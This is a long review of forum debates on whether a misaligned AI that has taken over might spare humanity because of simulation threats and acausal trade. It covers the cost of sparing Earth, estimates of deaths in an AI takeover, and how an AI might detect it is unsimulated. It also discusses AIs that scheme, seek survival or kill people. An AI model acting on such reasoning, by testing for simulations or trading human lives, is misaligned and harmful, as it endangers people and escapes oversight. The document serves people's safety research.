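An AI that has won can run simulations too, as Nelson had suggested. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, pointed out in the discussion that it could fill them with copies of its younger self that get no reward for restraint. Because the AI wins far more often than humans do, it needs far fewer simulations. If humans win with measure p and run s simulations, the AI can keep its younger self's probability of being in a human simulation to at most p′ by running about sp/p′ of its own. For example, if p is 0.001 and humans run a million simulations, the AI needs only 100,000 to keep that probability to 1%.

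Counter-simulations would sway an AI that considers only who is probably simulating it, but not one that compares payoffs. In the example, the million human simulations have a combined weight of 1,000, the AI's counter-simulations a weight of about 100,000, and the real world a weight of about 1. Restraint gains the AI 10 planets in the first group, loses nothing real in the second, and loses one planet in the third. The weighted gain is therefore 10,000 planets and the weighted loss is 1, the same as if there were no counter-simulations.

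Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that the AI would have to outbid the humans as well as outnumber their simulations. It would have to reward its copies for taking the Earth, which in this example would mean giving them about 10,000 planets in each world it controlled in order to keep one planet. If the AI cares about the total number of paperclips, this offer wouldn't tempt its copies, because those planets would have become paperclips anyway. Matolcsi thinks humans have an advantage in such an auction because some of them would give a whole galaxy for the Earth, whereas an AI with linear values would never give more than one planet for one planet.

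This reply is weaker for an AI that wants only to survive, since it can reward its copies by letting them run. Matolcsi admits that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its early self many times, and let every copy live forever, and that he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still thinks the AI would spare people, because doing so takes so little from it and improves its prospects if humans are simulating it.

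Bushnaq himself doubted that an arms race of simulations would happen. He thought an AI with a good decision theory would consider only its chance of winning and what humans would give it if they won. He compared the situation to a fight over a pie. If Alice would beat Bob with probability 1 − p, they might settle without fighting and leave Bob a share of about p. Simulations wouldn't increase Bob's share, and humanity's corresponding share might preserve it for only a year instead of a billion years. Greenblatt agreed with the analysis but thought a very small share would be enough, perhaps one hundred-millionth of the expected resources.

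### Paying the right AI

The winners would not know what kind of AI killed their counterparts, so they might give planets to the wrong kind. A paperclip maximiser may have no use for planets given to an AI that makes gold obelisks. Soares raised this objection to an earlier version of the trade. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, argued that if it takes 100 bits to describe a misaligned AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ kinds, and no civilisation could give 10 planets to each.

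Matolcsi answered that no single civilisation has to pay every kind of AI. Each successful civilisation can use a quantum event to choose which kind to pay. As with Nelson's simulators, choosing at random leaves the odds for any particular AI unchanged. Greenblatt thought this should work even if other branches don't exist, provided the AI is updateless and starts with reasonable beliefs about which worlds were possible.

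Soares then objected that the winners couldn't choose at random from the right set. He gave the example of a gas that starts squeezed into the corner of a box and spreads. Years later, anyone can invent plausible arrangements of its particles, but almost none of these would lead back to the corner if time ran in reverse. In the same way, the winners could invent plausible failed civilisations, but almost none would match the ones that existed. The winners would give nearly all their planets to AIs that had never threatened anybody. Soares guessed that even a very advanced civilisation might be left with 1,000 bits of uncertainty, which would make its offer to any real AI practically worthless.

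Matolcsi countered with a universe that contains just two AIs, one in the real world that wants paperclips and one in a simulation run by aliens that wants corkscrews. Neither knows whether it is simulated. Both know that giving up a planet earns them 10 real ones if they are simulated and nothing if they aren't. He expected both to give up the planet, even though the aliens had never copied the real AI or known what it wanted. The real AI can't tell a plausible history from one that actually happened, so it can't exploit the simulators' mistakes.

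The two men agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and called the argument that the payments would miss their target "incorrect". He conceded that even if the winners' guesses are spread very widely, AIs should accept the trade, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs inside them don't predictably want different things from the real ones. He also saw that the winners could avoid guessing by waiting until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch an AI. He still expected people's fate to depend mainly on aliens who might want to buy them, and he warned that a full superintelligence would be much harder to deceive than a young AI.

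### An AI that already knows its world is real

Matolcsi's AI commits to the bargain before it learns where it is. An AI that already knows where it is would be much harder to bargain with. It would be in the position of the agent in counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land tails and must decide whether to hand over the $100.

Here the humans' victory corresponds to heads and the AI's to tails. If p is 0.1 and the winning humans give the AI 20 planets, a policy of sparing the Earth is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 planets, before the AI knows who won. Once the AI knows that it is real, sparing the Earth loses it a planet. An AI that follows causal decision theory will take the Earth at that point unless it has already changed itself so that it can't, while an updateless AI will still spare it.

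Soares explained his attitude to such cases with a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can read her intentions will take her to town only if she is going to pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying. Soares says he would pay because, when he imagines refusing, he imagines having died in the desert, since the driver would have foreseen the refusal. His reason does not depend on an earlier commitment, so an AI that reasoned as he does would not need a binding change.

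It is less clear what such an AI should do about facts it could have worked out by thinking. In the same discussion, Greenblatt replaced the coin with the twentieth digit of pi. The predictor doesn't know the digit when it makes the deal, but the agent can look it up before she pays. Humanity's chances may be similar, because whether people could have solved alignment depends partly on facts about computer science. A superintelligence might conclude from those facts that people never had any hope. It would keep the bargain if it treated that conclusion like a coin toss that could have gone the other way, but if it decided that success was never a real possibility, it would consider the bargain worthless and take the Earth.

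A commenter named gb replied that the AI couldn't know this in advance. It would first have to find out how intelligent people are, and the simulators could require it to commit itself before it did. Habryka saw no need to hurry, since in ordinary acausal trade both sides are superintelligences with all the time they want to think. He seems right about mature superintelligences, but people's lives may depend on what the AI does before it becomes one. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it can't yet predict distant civilisations well. If its early behaviour doesn't depend on what those civilisations will do, they have no reason to offer anything in return. He thought a binding commitment from humanity might solve this.

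The AI could also put off the decision. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, suggested that it might keep people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, then kill them if the trade turned out not to work. Waiting would get the AI through the dangerous early period and keep its options open. Under Matolcsi's rules, however, an AI that waits gets nothing, because it has to commit before it can know whether the trade works.

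### Whether anyone can commit the winners

The AI also has to believe that successful worlds will reward it for sparing Earth. Matolcsi wrote that if he lived to see a good future, he would put a lot of his resources into the plan, and he encouraged others to promise the same. Shlegeris advised against making that promise because acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous. He said people should promise only to think hard about the idea later and to carry it out if it still seemed good.

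Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone could make the stronger promise, because nothing people do today would bind what they become after a superintelligence has transformed their lives. If the AI can't tell whether people will keep the promise, it has much less reason to accept the offer. Turchin replied that a young AI wouldn't know either way, so it would put the chance at about 50% and still accept.

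Turchin's reply is a matter of arithmetic. If w is the probability that the winners keep their promise, the AI's condition becomes

pwx > 1 − p.

With p at 0.1 and w at 0.5, the winners have to offer more than 18 planets instead of 9. A smaller w requires a larger offer but doesn't rule out a deal. If the AI were confident that the winners would change their minds, though, w might be so small that they could never offer enough.

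Matolcsi is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets in exchange for their survival seems obviously worthwhile to him. A million years after a happy outcome, he might decide that he had better uses for the same 10 planets. His promise was meant to urge his future self to help people in the failed worlds even though he himself was safe. Dai asked why the future self should listen, and compared him to a child who promises to spend any fortune he ever makes on comic books and action figures, then ignores the promise as an adult.

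Matolcsi thought the comparison supported him, because a rich adult who had solemnly promised as a child to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures would probably keep the promise. On a fortune of $1 billion, that would be $10. Dai answered that people today don't miss small sums because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. A future utilitarian using resources for the things she values in themselves may have no such diminishing returns, so a hundred-millionth of the universe would be a serious loss to her. Ben Pace, another commenter, knew adults who had kept promises to their younger selves but agreed that they were unusual.

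DiGiovanni agreed with Dai about the promise but asked why Dai then expected his future self to follow updateless decision theory, which also requires acts that no longer benefit the person who does them. Dai said that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he knew of no better one. If his future self followed it, he would do so because he thought it right, not because his younger self had promised anything. DiGiovanni himself cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. Dai found this view also puzzling, because a person who holds it sometimes wants to restrict the choices of her later self, who knows more than she does.

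This exchange shows that the winners face the same timing problem as the AI. By the time they have to pay, they know they have won. If they care only about one real world, paying gets them nothing, and an AI that can predict this won't spare anyone in return. If they believe the failed worlds exist as other branches and care about the people there, they still have a reason to pay, because the AIs in those branches spare people only if they expect payment.

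Matolcsi eventually agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific acts before people understand how acausal blackmail works. In a later comment he still made a looser promise, that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he would start by remembering how scary things had been. Greenblatt thought even this was mostly unnecessary, and that people and aliens would probably pay in practice.

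### Who would want to pay

A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible wherever it occurs, would reject the plan because it gives up several planets full of happy people to save one. Matolcsi accepts this and has some sympathy for the utilitarian view. But he also gives weight to the ordinary wish that his friends and their children should live. He compares his mind to a parliament in which the utilitarian members aren't interested in the deal and the rest vote for it.

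The plan is more attractive to people who get diminishing returns from more resources, because they would hardly miss the planets. If the winners divide up the universe, even a small minority of such people can give the planets from its own share. The plan fails only if everybody comes to hold values that are linear in resources, or if the majority forbids the minority to give the planets away. Matolcsi says such a future doesn't sound glorious to him.

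He challenged writers such as Soares and Yudkowsky, who warn parents that AI will probably kill their children. If they would refuse to give up a billionth of the universe to prevent those deaths, he wrote, they should admit that they care mainly about what humanity could do with the universe and that the children are an afterthought.

Habryka replied that anyone could win any argument with promises of this kind. He could promise to simulate huge numbers of early Earths on which everyone survives, then announce that AI won't kill anybody because nearly everyone is in one of his simulations. He could also promise to simulate worlds in which AI develops slowly, then declare that people who expect rapid progress are wrong. Greenblatt thought this comparison missed that Matolcsi's simulations are supposed to change how an AI treats people in the real world who would otherwise have died, while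 Habryka's would only add more surviving people to the count.

Habryka also wasn't sure that he would buy survival in failed worlds even if he could. He might prefer to recreate the early Earth as a reserve in the universe that humans had won, which seemed much easier. TsviBT, another commenter, suggested that friendly AIs could simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to die, and bring them out to live in the real one. These alternatives could satisfy a buyer who wants people like those who died to have lives, and they require no trade. A buyer who wants this Earth to carry on, with its families and history, would still need the AI's cooperation.

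In Habryka's view, the trade can increase the benefits of solving alignment but can't replace solving it, because the resources offered come only from worlds that succeeded. Anyone who wants to save the failed worlds should therefore still try to make them rarer. Matolcsi agreed, but disagreed with Habryka's further claim that the trade therefore gives people in a failed world no reason to expect to survive.

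### Limited goals and repugnant ones

For an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, Matolcsi proposed the larger bargain, in which it builds a successor that shares human goals and hands over power. Even an AI that harms people would keep some chance of survival. Every simulated AI should be better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that his offer isn't a threat. He also added a rule to avoid penalising AIs that might choose not to scheme and let their makers train them to share human goals. The winners would save a copy of such an AI from before the training changed it, revive the copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed back power.

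Greenblatt expected the larger bargain to fail. If an AI would give up a universe because somebody might be simulating it, other simulators would make the same demand and compete until there was almost nothing left to gain. Matolcsi agreed that this was likely on reflection, but thought humans might be the first simulators the AI thought of, in which case they could get their concessions before anyone else.

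An AI trained on human writing may also want something that the winners can't give it in good conscience. Matolcsi considers this more likely than most of the other ways the plan could fail. He would let the AI fill its planets with rats on heroin, but if it wanted to do something atrocious, the winners couldn't give it 10 planets for that. They would promise to look for a substitute that the AI found equally attractive. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might accept 30 planets stocked with robot foxes in place of 10 with real ones. The winners might even offer the AI a lot to give up the worst of its plans for the rest of the universe, which a utilitarian would also have reason to support.

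Some goals leave no room for compromise. For example, an AI might want to do something specifically to the people in its own world, and only if they are real. It would expect the simulators to offer nothing it would accept, so it would have no reason to spare the Earth, and Matolcsi concedes that it would destroy it.

### The minds in the simulations

A convincing simulation of a takeover contains billions of people who live through it. Matolcsi would require the winners to do everything they can to ensure that everyone they create ends up glad to have existed. The simplest way would be to fill the simulation with philosophical zombies, beings that act exactly like people but have no experiences, or with willing actors from outside. If the AI would notice the difference, the winners would have to create real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they suffered.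 He prefers the zombies and actors because not everyone believes that later happiness can make up for every harm.

He can't apply the same solution to the AI. If the winners simulated only AIs without experiences, a real AI that had experiences would know it wasn't in a simulation and could do as it pleased. The winners therefore have to create AIs that may be able to suffer. Greenblatt suggested avoiding this by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it in full, which would be enough for an updateless AI. Matolcsi doubted that anybody could accurately predict such a complex mind without creating something that had experiences.

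Anything the winners would refuse to simulate gives a real AI a way to recognise that it is real. Matolcsi describes an AI that is always miserable because so little of the universe consists of paperclips, but doesn't want to be shut down because it still hopes to make more. Decent simulators would never create such an AI, so it could infer that nobody was simulating it and kill everyone. An AI that wasn't miserable might try to create one that was, to see whether anybody stopped it. Matolcsi's rules count this as testing the simulation, and the winners would step in before it succeeded. But he would not relax his principle to simulate the miserable AI itself. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one, and would rather leave that gap in the plan than create a being that could never be glad it was alive.

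## What sparing Earth costs and who could pay, 2023 to 2026

Matolcsi's winners have to offer the AI more than it loses by sparing people. The calculations so far have counted that loss as one planet, whose matter and sunlight are worth almost nothing to an AI that can have billions of galaxies. But sparing people might also delay the start of the AI's expansion, and even a short delay could lose it far more than a planet. Whether anyone can offer enough to make up for that depends on how many worlds survive.

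### The sunlight that reaches Earth

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson swarm. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun. It blocks a disc of area πr², while the Sun's light at that distance spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The share that reaches Earth is therefore

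πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under one part in two billion.

Yudkowsky compares a request to spare Earth to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he expects Arnault to say no. He is answering people who think Earth will be safe because the Solar System is so large, and he argues that a low price is not in itself a reason to pay. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that. But he would have a reason to hand over $77 if somebody offered him $100 for it, and more people can afford to make such an offer when the price is low.

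Keeping people alive takes even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

"Eternity in six hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes a schedule for building a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Self-replicating machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into enough mirrors to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Because the machines multiply exponentially, they move most of the material in the last four years. On that schedule, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for 27 years, fall by a few per cent in the 28th, and mostly disappear in the last two or three. The surface would freeze within months, but the oceans hold so much heat that they would take centuries to freeze.

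The AI could prevent this by keeping collectors off the line between the Sun and Earth. If they moved aside as Earth passed, the gap would take up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere at any moment. If the AI instead kept the line clear all year, it would have to leave a thin ring empty, about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. These figures treat the Sun as a point. It is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, so a moving gap that left people a view of the whole Sun would take up about 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a permanent ring would take up a little under 1%, which is still a small part of one star's output.

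Steering collectors around a gap would probably add little work, since the AI has to steer them anyway. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a paper on the relics that alien civilisations might leave behind, finds that an unguided full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself almost at once through collisions. But the AI would have to maintain the gap for as long as the swarm lasts, because failed collectors could drift into it. An AI that spared Earth at first and later lost interest could still let the planet freeze.

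### What a delay costs

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that anyone starting from Earth could reach (*The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. As space expands, some of those galaxies pass out of reach every year, even for a traveller moving at nearly the speed of light. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, which is three or four galaxies.

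Ord considers this rate of loss slow and uses it to argue that humanity has no need to rush into space, but it is very fast for an AI deciding whether to spare a single planet. One part in five billion of 10²¹ stars is 200 billion stars a year, or more than 6,000 every second. An AI with linear values would therefore rather give up the Solar System than start its expansion one second later, and it would value the sunlight that reaches Earth far less than that second.

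Sparing people might slow the AI because the fastest way to expand could be to turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. Heavy industry produces heat as well as pollution. If factories released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C, and a superintelligence trying to expand quickly might want to release far more.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi used Ord's figure and then considered a larger loss. If aliens are also expanding, they will take some of the territory that a late AI fails to reach. He reasoned that they must be at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have conquered Earth already, and that a year's delay would therefore make the AI lose at most one part in 100 million of its territory. (Comparing volumes instead of distances would roughly triple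 that figure.) He thought enough people would want to save their families that the winners could offer up to one part in ten million.

Matolcsi also doubted that the AI would be in such a hurry. Before launching probes it could never call back, a sensible AI would want to make sure they would keep its goals, and to think about simulations and acausal trade. If that took years, it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime and might lose nothing by leaving people alone.

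Oliver Habryka pointed out that delay also puts the AI itself at risk, because each year it holds back is another year in which a hostile AI could appear or an asteroid could hit. This risk could easily matter more than the lost galaxies. If a year's delay raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected loss would be 5,000 times what the expansion of space takes away in that year.

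Other writers think that a superintelligence could make itself safe without killing people. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the guards would need few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Both views may be right at different times, because an AI that has only just taken over has rivals to fear and few guards, but would have much less reason to worry once it had a secure industrial base.

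### How many people would die

Shulman was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), in which Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would use the biosphere as fuel and would also want to stop humans from building a second superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose a billionth in five years of delay and a trillionth in less than two days. Christiano expected keeping Earth livable to slow the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by only hours or days on views like Soares's.

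When the loss is that small, a weak preference either way can decide what the AI does. Christiano noted that people would readily spend more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many minor causes, such as treating fictional characters well. He also thought humanity would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely reasons were violence by AIs too weak to win without it, AIs with unusual wishes about Earth or its people, and wars between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could win one side a much larger share of everything.

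Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about such outcomes, because losing the rest of the universe mattered far more to him. He also expected that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans would replace them with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. Shulman replied that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die needs to be right.

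Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He thought that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and so would use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Preserving Earth's environment as well would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the copies might use about a trillionth. The options that use fewer resources could leave the survivors in a shelter on a planet whose oceans had boiled away, or with no planet at all.

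His estimate for deaths, given that a misaligned AI takes over, goes roughly as follows.

- He puts an 85% chance on the AI having at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because somebody would pay it. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves about 70%.
- Allowing for AIs with stronger motives and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts a 25% chance on industrial expansion killing a large share of humanity. This includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
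- Some AIs might actively want to kill people. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Putting these together, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects an average of 35% of people to be killed, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive. That figure averages very different outcomes. Some critics expect few outcomes near the middle, because people who saw that the AI was about to boil the oceans would fight back as hard as they could, which would give the AI a new reason to exterminate them.

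Greenblatt called these low-effort notes and later became slightly less optimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He also put a 35% chance on AIs caring enough to give up more than one ten-billionth of their resources without getting anything in return. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

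### Why a small motive may not be enough

Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI having a motive to give up a fixed share of its resources, however rich it becomes. An AI may instead place a fixed value on each person. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person killed and gains 1,000 units for each star it controls. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion units, as much as it would gain from eight million stars, so the commenter thought it would slow its expansion to let them live.

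Ord's figures suggest otherwise. With 10²¹ stars at stake, a year's delay loses 200 billion of them, worth 2 × 10¹⁴ units to this AI. It would give up about eight million stars to save everyone on Earth, so it would wait only about 21 minutes.

Greenblatt lists other ways a small motive to spare Earth could fail. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss, regardless of its effect on distant galaxies. If several AIs were racing each other, one that paused for people might fall behind. A very small priority can also be neglected, as often happens in human organisations. Paying the AI would help with some of these problems, but the payment has to cover what the AI believes it would lose. For an impatient AI, Ord's figure would be far too low.

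The same commenter disagreed with Greenblatt about how likely any motive was. He put 1% on the AI caring about people because of its training, 1% on trade with branches where humanity survived, and 5–10% on dealings with aliens. These add up to no more than about 12%, against Greenblatt's 85%. He expected that if people lost, they would not have come close to winning, and that branches where they survived would be so rare that the survivors had "very very little to bargain with".

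### Counting the branches that survive

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that your estimate of humanity's chance of surviving can be very different from the share of branches in which it survives. Suppose you put the chance at 20% because you are unsure whether alignment is easy enough for civilisation to get by without much competence or far too hard for it. Humanity survives in nearly every branch if alignment is easy, and in hardly any if it is hard. An AI that has taken over is probably in a world where alignment is hard, so the survivors it could trade with may control almost none of the branches and have little to offer.

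Soares measured how rare the survivors might be in quantum coin flips, each of which splits the world into two branches of equal measure. If survival requires n flips to come up the right way, the survivors have a measure of 2⁻ⁿ. He said that at 75 flips, if the AI had linear values, the survivors would struggle to get even one star for the people in the losing branches, even if they traded everything they had.

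Soares's figure of 75 flips is about right. After 75 flips, the survivors would own 2⁻⁷⁵ of the reachable universe, or roughly 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If a star is 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, as Soares assumed in 2022, they could still buy one with about 4% of what they owned, and would be unable to buy one at about 80 flips. If there are only 10²¹ stars, each is a larger share of the total, and the limit falls to about 70 flips. Soares later explained that 75 flips was the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not an estimate of humanity's actual position.

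Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that nobody who works on alignment could believe the odds were that bad. Greenblatt's version of the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose that if Soares had never existed, the chance of an AI takeover would be at least one in 10 billion higher. If his work made much less difference than that, he should perhaps be doing something else. (Matolcsi suggested buying bed nets against malaria.)
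2. Soares's birth depended on tiny accidents, so a single quantum flip about 35 years ago could have decided whether somebody equally useful existed.
3. A person can't raise the share of branches that survive by one in 10 billion unless at least that many survive.

On this argument, at least one in 10 billion of the branches that split off in the past 35 years survive, which is almost four trillion times as many as 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt also applied the argument to branches that split off only ten years ago. Ten flips might change the weather, or who caught a cold, and give Soares an extra week at work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the surviving share would still be about one in 10 trillion.

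Greenblatt admitted that the argument was "a bit messy", because it averages over different ways the world might be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that alignment is a close call, in which case Soares improves the odds by one in 100 million, and a 99% chance that it is hopeless, in which case survivors have a measure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Soares's expected contribution is then one in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed. But if an AI takes over, the world is almost certainly the hopeless one, where survivors have too little measure to trade for anything. Soares similarly replied that he works on alignment for the sake of the worlds where it matters, which isn't evidence about how many branches survive in the others. The average is relevant to an updateless AI that treats the difficulty of alignment as something that could have turned out differently, like the digit of pi in Greenblatt's earlier puzzle.

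Matolcsi's better argument, which also applies in the hard world, is that many accidents could save people without making alignment any easier. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the production of advanced chips, and El Salvador's president might hear a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and allow the experiments. Even if survival required five independent accidents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the share of surviving branches would be 10⁻¹⁵, equivalent to about 50 flips. Humanity would be more than 75 flips from survival only if it had no route of that kind.

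Soares's best guess was that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 flips starting in 2024, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and said he was open to argument. If the flips started 50 years earlier, he thought 75 would very likely be enough, because that many could change who was born. So a share as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ seems too pessimistic if one counts branches that split off decades ago, but this doesn't show that the share is anywhere near one in a thousand.

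### Near and distant branches

Soares thought there was no good answer to how far back one should look for survivors. Branches that split off shortly before the end contain the same people, who have strong reason to care about their other selves, but humanity survives in almost none of those branches. In his example, once people could hear the AI's factories coming, nothing could plausibly save them in any branch. He was unsure whether the point of no return came weeks, months or years before that, but he didn't think it was decades.

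More of the branches that split off long ago survive, but they contain different people, who might prefer to help worlds more like their own and have many failed worlds to choose from. Soares observed that people are very particular about who counts as themselves. A friend of his once tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, lost, and was sad that a different person would eat it.

Matolcsi answered that what matters is the ratio of failed branches to surviving ones, not the number of failed worlds, because a distant civilisation has many branches of its own as well as many to save. Soares gave an example that fits this, in which one branch in a billion develops a much wiser civilisation and survives, while all the others fail. The survivors could use 30 coin flips to choose one failed branch, and spend a millionth of their universe on it. Averaged over all the branches, each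 failed world would receive 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe. That equals a billion stars at Soares's figure of 10⁻²⁴ each, but it would make up for less than three minutes of delay.

Soares originally objected to this scheme because the survivors wouldn't know which failed civilisations had really existed, but he withdrew the objection while he and Matolcsi were still working out the terms of a bet on it. Whether the survivors would be willing to pay is still in doubt. Greenblatt thought a compromise was possible. Someone over 50 was already alive when branches split off 35 years ago, and she would probably care about the other version of herself and her children there, perhaps at least a tenth as much as if the split had just happened. Few people would feel that way about a branch that split off in the 1880s.

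The date of the split also affects whether people today can help themselves. Matolcsi believed that their willingness to pay was evidence that survivors elsewhere would pay, so in a sense their decision helped to save them. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would have done the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a wise civilisation that split off long ago, but not for branches that contain the same people, whose decisions are likely to match.

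### Competing bids

Human survivors in other branches may also have to compete with other AIs when they offer a trade to save Earth. Soares imagined an AI in another branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last planet into staples. If that AI's branch has a much larger measure than the survivors' branches, its offer could easily be worth more than theirs.

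Suppose human survivors have a measure of one in 10 billion and offer 1% of their universe. The AI values that offer at 10⁻¹² of a universe. If a staple maximiser has a measure of 1% and offers only a billionth of its universe, the AI values its offer at 10⁻¹¹ of a universe, ten times as much.

It's harder to see why the staple maximiser would make this offer. If its values are linear and it cares equally about a planet of staples wherever it is, it gains nothing by giving up two such planets in its own branch for one in the paperclip maximiser's, unless that branch has more than twice the measure. And as with the simulators who wanted gold obelisks, even a generous bidder would compete with people only if it wanted Earth in particular.

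The strongest competition may come from bidders who want something else done with people, such as having them scanned and stored, a deal the AI could also make with an alien buyer. Delay is another problem, because every trading partner who expects a share of the AI's future resources loses if the AI waits.

Soares concluded that rescuing people would probably take nearly everything the survivors had, if they had enough at all, because survivors are rare, have other commitments and would have to compete with rival offers. He didn't think it would be worth it. The rival offers are the most speculative part of his argument, since nobody has shown that any of them conflict with leaving people alive.

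### The price at different survival rates

Survivors would have to give the AI roughly its loss divided by their measure, p. (The exact multiplier is (1 − p)/p, which hardly differs from 1/p when p is small.) The table shows this amount as a share of everything the survivors own. It assumes a star is 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe and uses Ord's rate for delays, except in the last column, which uses Matolcsi's upper figure for a universe with alien rivals.

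| Survivors' measure | One star | A month's delay | A year's delay | A year's delay with alien rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0017% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ | 17% | 2 times all they have | 100 times all they have |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 4% | over 600 billion times all they have | nearly 8 trillion times all they have | nearly 400 trillion times all they have |

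If the survival rate is one in 10 billion, survivors could buy a star for 10⁻¹⁴ of their universe. A year's delay would cost twice what they own, so they could pay for at most six months. Greenblatt acknowledged that a survival rate this low was "rough from a trade perspective", and Matolcsi agreed that it would be hard to keep people physically alive on those terms.

The deal looks much better if human survival is merely unlikely. Matolcsi thought that humans who won would readily give up one ten-millionth of the universe. That would cover a month's delay if humans won at least one world in about 6,000, and a year's delay if they won one in 500. With alien rivals, humans would have to win about one world in 11 to cover a year. The billionth of the universe that he challenged Soares to give up would cover a year only if humans won at least one world in six.

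Survivors without enough resources to trade for a delay could ask the AI to scan everyone instead. The AI could then kill everyone's body during its expansion and give the copies a star once it had plenty to spare. If scanning everyone takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, as Greenblatt guessed, then at a survival rate of one in 10 billion, survivors would have to give up 1% of their universe in exchange. Matolcsi was willing to give only two planets for this outcome, and many people would consider it death.

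## Other civilisations as buyers, observers and sources of norms, 2014 to 2026

Humans who survived in other branches can trade for Earth's survival only if there are enough of them. Alien civilisations might be plentiful even if humanity almost always fails at alignment, but if alignment is hard for everyone, most of them will have lost to their own AIs. Aliens also have much less reason than humanity's descendants to care about Earth. An AI that wanted to please them would have to work out what they want, and it might conclude that this is something other than a living planet.

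### An AI that outsiders can pay

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested building an AI that would want to deal with outsiders from the start, as a fallback if nobody worked out in time how to give an AI good values. A leading candidate for the ideal goal was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but nobody knows how to program that. In the Hail Mary approach, the builders give the AI the simpler goal of following the lead of superintelligences elsewhere and hope that some of them have values close to human ones.

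In the original version, the AI would copy whatever structures it believed alien superintelligences were building. To do this, it would need a measure of similarity, and a crude physical measure might rate a large man as more similar to a cylinder of his size than to a small man. In another version, the AI would imagine an alien superintelligence receiving a message that asked for a program, and would run whatever it thought the alien would send. The alien might send a program that carried out humanity's wishes, or one that carried out the alien's own.

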